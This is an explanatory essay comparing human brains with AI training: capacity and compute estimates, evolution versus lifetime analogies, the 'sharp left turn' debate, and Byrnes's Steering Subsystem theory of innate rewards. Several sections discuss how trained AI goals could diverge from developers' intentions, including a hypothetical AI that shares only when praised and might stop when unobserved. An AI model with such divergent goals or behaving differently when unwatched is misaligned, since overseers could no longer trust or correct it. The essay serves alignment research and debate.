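| Size | The brain has about 100 times as many learned numbers as a model, if learning can set every synapse. This doesn't show that the model learns better. | The brain's total rises by about 1%. Same verdict. | The brain's capacity rises about 180-fold, so the count of synapses no longer measures its size. The argument fails at its first step. |
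| Data | A model gets 10,000 to 100,000 times as many words. The gap is real and unexplained. | Same verdict. | Same verdict. |
| Computation | A lifetime takes about 10²⁴ operations, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as many. The forecast was too low. | Same verdict. | A lifetime takes between about 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, depending on how often neurons read the store. The overshoot may be much smaller. |

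Per-neuron settings do not change the estimate of computation, because a simulation has to apply each neuron's firing threshold whether or not learning set it.

An intracellular store could raise the estimate of the brain's computation, depending on how often neurons read it. If each of 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons read all million bits in its store once a second, at one operation per bit, the brain would perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ extra operations per second. Over a lifetime this comes to nearly 10²⁶ operations, which would reduce the ratio of Grok 4's training computation to the brain's from 500 to about 6. If neurons read the store only occasionally, the brain's total would stay close to 10²⁴.

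A large molecular store would also undermine Gwern's proposal, which depends on the brain's spare capacity consisting of adjustable connections that take part in every calculation. Molecules that recorded facts for later use would add capacity without giving the network more ways to reach a general rule. The brain's storage capacity could then be enormous without its size explaining any of the brain's ability to generalise.

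## Comparing childhood and evolution with the training that shapes an AI's goals

People also compare AI training with evolution or childhood to predict what an AI will want. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so some AI safety researchers think an AI may not want what its developers train it to pursue. Others point out that children learn many of their values from the people around them, and hope that a model trained on human data will do the same. Some researchers think we can't learn much from either comparison.

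### Evolution as training

*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* began as a reply to a friend who was amazed that children learn language from so much less data than ChatGPT. It argues that ChatGPT's training should be compared with evolution rather than with childhood, because training produced ChatGPT and evolution produced the human brain. On this view, a child who learns a language is making small adjustments to inherited knowledge, as the linguist Noam Chomsky suggested, and ChatGPT's equivalent of a lifetime is a single conversation.

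In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares AI training with learning over a lifetime rather than with evolution. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The two comparisons differ in which parts of biology they match to which parts of AI development.

| In humans | If evolution is training | If a lifetime is training |
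|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Engineers writing the code |
| Genome | The model's weights | The code that builds and trains the model |
| Learning during life | What the model picks up in a conversation | Training |
| What an adult knows | The model's internal record of the conversation | The trained weights |

According to the first comparison, ChatGPT knows that Lincoln was a president much as a child knows to pull a hand away from a hot oven. Only if someone mentions Lincoln in the conversation does it know about him the way an adult does.

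A commenter objected that the genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, and estimated that people learn about 99.9% of the information in their synapses during their lives. The commenter thought evolution was more like the few kilobytes of code that define a network's structure. They thought childhood was closer to fine-tuning, the shorter training stage after pretraining, but didn't consider that a good match either. The author replied that short programs can do a great deal, and guessed that ten megabytes of compressed code would be more than enough to automate a human, if anyone knew what to write.

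The author later withdrew most of the essay, conceding that there was no compelling reason to think children need evolution's "data", and that they also receive a huge amount of information that isn't language. The retraction also distinguished how strongly an inherited bias affects learning from how much information it takes to specify that bias, which matters for the argument about values.

### A lifetime as training

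*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* sets three conditions for the evolution comparison to hold. An automated search has to find the AI. The search has to do the real design work, so that the engineers don't know how the AI learns or thinks. And the AI has to work without further help from the search, just as a person can answer a question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

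Byrnes doubts that all three will hold for AGI, because he expects engineers to write its learning algorithm themselves. He argues that automated search is best at finding programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as an image classifier, which needs countless details about what things look like. A learning algorithm takes a lot of computation to run and rests on a few general principles, so people are better placed to design it. He adds that engineers who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines.

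Language models complicate this division. Engineers wrote the procedure that trains them, but the trained models can also learn from what they read in a conversation, an ability nobody wrote by hand. Byrnes acknowledges this about GPT-3 but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. If he is wrong, training will have produced a learner, as evolution did, and the evolution comparison will fit better than he thinks. So the right comparison depends partly on what kind of AI people build.

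The lifetime comparison isn't exact either. People keep updating what they know while they think, whereas a model like GPT-3 answers questions with fixed weights. Byrnes expects AGI to keep learning as people do. If it does, later learning could change its goals even after developers have checked them at the end of training.

### Could alignment fail suddenly?

An AI is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended. In 2022 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its alignment does not. He based this partly on human history. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both helped them pass on their genes. People can now reason about genes, but they haven't adopted genetic success as their goal, and many use condoms so they can have sex without having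 children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, has suggested why abilities might extend further than goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which show the learner that something needs correcting. But if a goal fits every situation in training and would lead to disaster elsewhere, nothing in training exposes the problem.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* sets out the argument that evolution is like a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), that humans don't want to minimise that loss, and that AIs therefore won't want to minimise theirs. The essay objects that evolution has no goals, but accepts that the argument can be stated without assuming any. In that form, the argument is that selecting for a result need not produce something that wants that result. Humans show that this can happen, but one case is weak evidence of how often it will happen in AI training,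 which works differently.

Quintin Pope argues that the differences are so large that the human case is useless for predicting a sharp left turn. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he attributes humanity's sudden progress to the easing of an unusual bottleneck. An animal learns throughout its life, but it passes on its genes and almost none of what it learned. Culture let humans keep some of that learning from one generation to the next.

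Pope's rough estimate is that culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. The estimate assumes that one brain update gathers as much information as one generation of selection, though Pope thinks a brain update probably gathers more.

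AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They get the most from a computing budget by training one large model rather than splitting it across millions of training runs for much smaller ones. Pope therefore expects no sudden gain like the one humans had. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly if AIs did AI research or collected their own training data, but he would study those processes directly.

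Pope also rejects contraception as an example of goals that fail in a new environment. Each modern brain starts afresh and learns from modern experiences, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. The different results of two runs on different data don't show that a trained system will change its goals when its surroundings change.

He is right about individual people, but developers also train each new model on different data, and they want every model to be aligned. If the same innate drives lead to different goals in different surroundings, developers have reason to worry that rewards that worked well for an earlier model may not work as well for a new one.

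Critics also dispute Pope's account of the jump in human abilities. Many animals already learn from their parents by imitation, so the bottleneck was never complete, and nobody knows exactly what changed when human culture began to develop quickly. Even if Pope is right about the cause, the human case could still be weak evidence that alignment is hard. If people had gained their modern abilities and still cared mainly about spreading their genes, that would surely have made alignment look easier.

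In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes replies that passing on ideas explains only part of human progress. People also have to judge which ideas are good and build on them. If mathematicians spent a month locked in a building with only pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell when an idea makes sense. In January 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree, though he warned that his judgement might soon be out of date.

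This matters for alignment because new knowledge creates new choices. Our drives evolved before people invented video games and hormonal birth control. An AI that made its own discoveries could likewise face choices that its training never covered, even if nobody moved it to a new environment.

Byrnes suggests replacing evolution in the comparison with an imaginary engineer called Ev. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes it, Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. Ev stands for an AI's programmers, and human learning stands for the AI's training. The danger in this version comes from Ev's long absence, so programmers who kept checking and correcting their AI would be in a better position, if they could recognise a bad goal.

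Pope expects existing alignment methods to keep working after most improvements in AI. He lists several methods and eleven recent technical advances, such as better ways to choose a model's size, and doubts that any advance would badly disrupt any method. This is some evidence that the methods are robust, but Soares is worried about systems far more capable than those on which researchers have tested the methods.

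### The argument from the size of the genome

The commenter's point about the genome can also support an optimistic argument about AI's goals:

1. The genome can hold only about 6 × 10⁹ bits, and only some of them affect the brain.
2. A brain's synapses can hold far more, so nearly all the information in them must come from experience.
3. A person's values are part of that information, so people must learn most of their values.
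4. A model trained on enough human data could therefore learn human values too.

The first step is sound. The second leaves out chance and counts the brain's whole capacity as learned content. Even if experience did supply 99.9% of the information in a brain, the third step would fail, because the number of bits in something doesn't measure its influence.

Imagine an AI with a trillion weights that has learned to predict the results of its actions. It has some food and a hungry neighbour. It predicts that keeping all the food will bring it 2 units of benefit and the neighbour none, while sharing will bring it 1 unit and the neighbour 2. It chooses whichever action scores higher under a fixed rule:

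reward = own benefit + k × neighbour's benefit

| Value of k | Score for keeping | Score for sharing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Keep |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Share |

The AI's knowledge is the same in both rows, but changing one number, k, reverses its choice. At 16 bits per weight, the network takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If k has 16 possible values, specifying it takes 4 bits, or one part in 4 trillion of that total. Yet k affects every choice in which the AI's interests conflict with someone else's.

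During training, k would also affect what the AI learns. An AI that gained reward from helping might spend more time finding out what its neighbours need, and many of its weights would end up different from those of an AI with k = 0. Someone who traced the information in those weights to its source would correctly attribute nearly all of it to experience, but would not learn from this that k caused the two AIs' experiences to differ so much.

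The example doesn't show that human values are innate, because what an AI has learned also affects what it does. An AI with k = 1 would keep the food if it wrongly believed its neighbour had already eaten. To find out how much a rule or an experience influences someone's values, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed, rather than just count bits.

The fourth step needs its own support. To predict human writing, a model has to learn what people value, but it could also predict what a miser will say without becoming miserly. Later training partly determines which of the attitudes it can imitate will guide its own behaviour. The commenter notes that a comparatively small amount of fine-tuning gives ChatGPT its distinctive personality. This partly supports the optimists, because developers can draw on values the model has already learned to represent. But it also shows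 that a small part of training can have a large effect on behaviour.

### The learning and steering subsystems

If a short rule can direct a large learner, a small genome could strongly influence what people want. Byrnes thinks the brain works this way. In *Two subsystems* (last revised 2026), he calls the regions that learn from scratch, including the cortex, the Learning Subsystem. His Steering Subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited reflexes and drives and sends reward signals that influence what the Learning Subsystem learns.

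Differences in what the brainstem rewards could explain why people and squirrels learn such different things with similar kinds of cortex. As a simplified example, Byrnes suggests that a human's brainstem might reward gaining status, while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts.

The Steering Subsystem needs its own senses because the genome can't specify which neurons in the cortex will come to represent a particular thing. Each mouse's visual cortex might learn to recognise an approaching bird using a different group of neurons, so the brainstem circuit that makes mice run from birds needs its own inherited detector.

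Many human motives involve ideas that no inherited circuit could detect. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, gives an example in his essay in Asterisk. He would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admired, but his brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect the learned concept to the feeling of shame.

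Marblestone explains how this might work for spiders. When something small and dark scuttles towards a person, the Steering Subsystem makes them flinch. Neurons elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala, receive signals from the cortex and learn to predict the flinch just before it happens, by strengthening the inputs that help and weakening the others. If the cortex already has neurons that represent spiders, those become useful inputs. Later, hearing the words "there's a spider on your back" activates the same neurons, and the person shudders without seeing anything. The genome only has to specify the flinch and a way of learning to predict it.

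Such a system would need little genetic information. In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Dwarkesh Patel observed that a reward function can be a single line of code, so even a thousand would take up little space. Marblestone added that inherited circuits probably need many special types of neuron, so that the right cells can recognise and connect to one another. The variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem fits this idea but doesn't show that those cells calculate rewards.

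There is more direct evidence that brains generate complicated rewards. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises until its own song matches. Some of its dopamine neurons, which send signals that guide learning, respond to how close each note comes to the memorised version. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of a brain region that learns associations. In mice, some neurons in the hypothalamus make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

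None of this shows that Thought Assessors produce shame or a sense of justice in people. Marblestone says the theory isn't fully worked out, and that testing it properly would probably require large brain-mapping projects. The evidence is much better for the weaker claim that inherited circuits produce some of the rewards that guide learning.

### What this implies for an AI's goals

Byrnes divides the drives that a Steering Subsystem could contain into three groups. The first group contains drives that an AI may need to become intelligent at all, such as curiosity and perhaps an urge to pay attention to people and language. The second contains other human drives, including those behind compassion and guilt, which seem unnecessary for intelligence. The third contains drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

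He expects developers to build the first group because their AI won't work without it, and to add whatever they want from the third. He expects them to leave out human social instincts unless someone works out how those instincts function and persuades developers to include them. Without those instincts, a brain-like AI could learn everything people know about kindness and still have no motive to be kind.

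Byrnes thinks some people show that it is possible to understand human values without sharing them. He says that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. His evidence comes partly from knowing a couple of them well, and it doesn't show that their instincts differed from birth, because experience could have contributed. But it is a good reason not to assume that anyone who understands human values will share them.

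Byrnes's scheme applies best to an AI that keeps learning from rewards throughout its life. Marblestone notes that if language models can become generally intelligent without working like a brain, the theory has little bearing on their safety. Developers also use rewards to train language models, but those rewards act on a network that has already learned a great deal from human writing. The result may depend on that earlier learning much more than it would in an AI that started with random weights.

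The theory could also help AI developers. Marblestone mentions Hinton's idea that AI might need something like a maternal instinct, which lets a baby influence a more intelligent and powerful parent. If neuroscientists learned how the brain produces this instinct, developers could try to build a similar reward for AI. But Marblestone warns that even someone who perfectly understood how the human brain steers itself might not know how to steer a superintelligence.

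### Can culture and reflection change innate drives?

People don't always do what their innate drives reward. Monks take vows of celibacy, and many people refuse an addictive drug because they can foresee what it would do to them. Some devote their lives to helping people who won't be born for centuries. Innate drives don't obviously reward this, and people only thought of doing it after a long cultural history. Someone who believes that people learn their values could therefore argue that a reward rule only begins to shape a child's values, and that culture and reflection do most of the later shaping.

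Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, develop through a complicated interaction between innate drives and learning. Culture can therefore change a person's goals without changing their drives, but in his account only if the person already has drives that respond to what the culture offers.

In the food example, suppose k = 0, so the AI gains nothing from its neighbour's benefit, but the rule also gives it one unit of reward for each unit of praise. If its community gives two units of praise for sharing, sharing scores 1 + 2 = 3, while keeping the food still scores 2. The AI now shares because of what it learned from its community. If the rule gave no reward for praise, the same community would have no effect on its choice.

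This AI might stop sharing when nobody could see it. People often keep behaving well in private, so human learning must involve more than this simple rule. They may come to imagine what others would think, or form habits that no longer depend on praise. Someone may also follow an argument to a conclusion that nobody around them accepts. Byrnes would probably reply that people reflect because their drives make coherence or approval feel good. That may be true, but a drive for coherence wouldn't determine which conclusions they reach.

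Culture therefore weakens the claim that innate rewards fix human goals, but it doesn't rescue the argument from the size of the genome. To show that human data would give an AI human values, the optimists need evidence that the AI responds to that data as people do. A person raised among other people learns from human data with human drives, which a model lacks unless its developers supply something like them.

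### How much depends on where the brain stores learning

If synapses store what people learn and inherited cell types provide most of the design, the genome corresponds well to the code that builds and trains a neural network, and the learned synaptic strengths to its weights. Byrnes's rule of thumb makes the same division.

The division between inherited design and learned content would be less clean if neurons also learned by changing which genes they use. Researchers identify cell types largely from gene activity, so their measurements could mix the two. A scientist who wanted to copy the inherited reward system would then have to separate it from the effects of experience, such as a rat's lasting appetite for salt after repeated shortages.

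The argument about goals hardly depends on where the brain stores what it learns. In the food example, changing k from 0 to 1 reverses the choice regardless of whether k is stored in a synapse, an ion channel or a molecule of RNA. Byrnes says that the Learning Subsystem's adjustable parameters are usually assumed to be synaptic strengths, calls this controversial, and continues without trying to settle it.

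Where the brain stores what it learns matters more to someone who hopes to preserve a person's values by copying their connectome. If experience had adjusted a few reward settings inside neurons of the hypothalamus, the connectome wouldn't show those changes. The copy might then keep nearly everything the person knew but make different choices.
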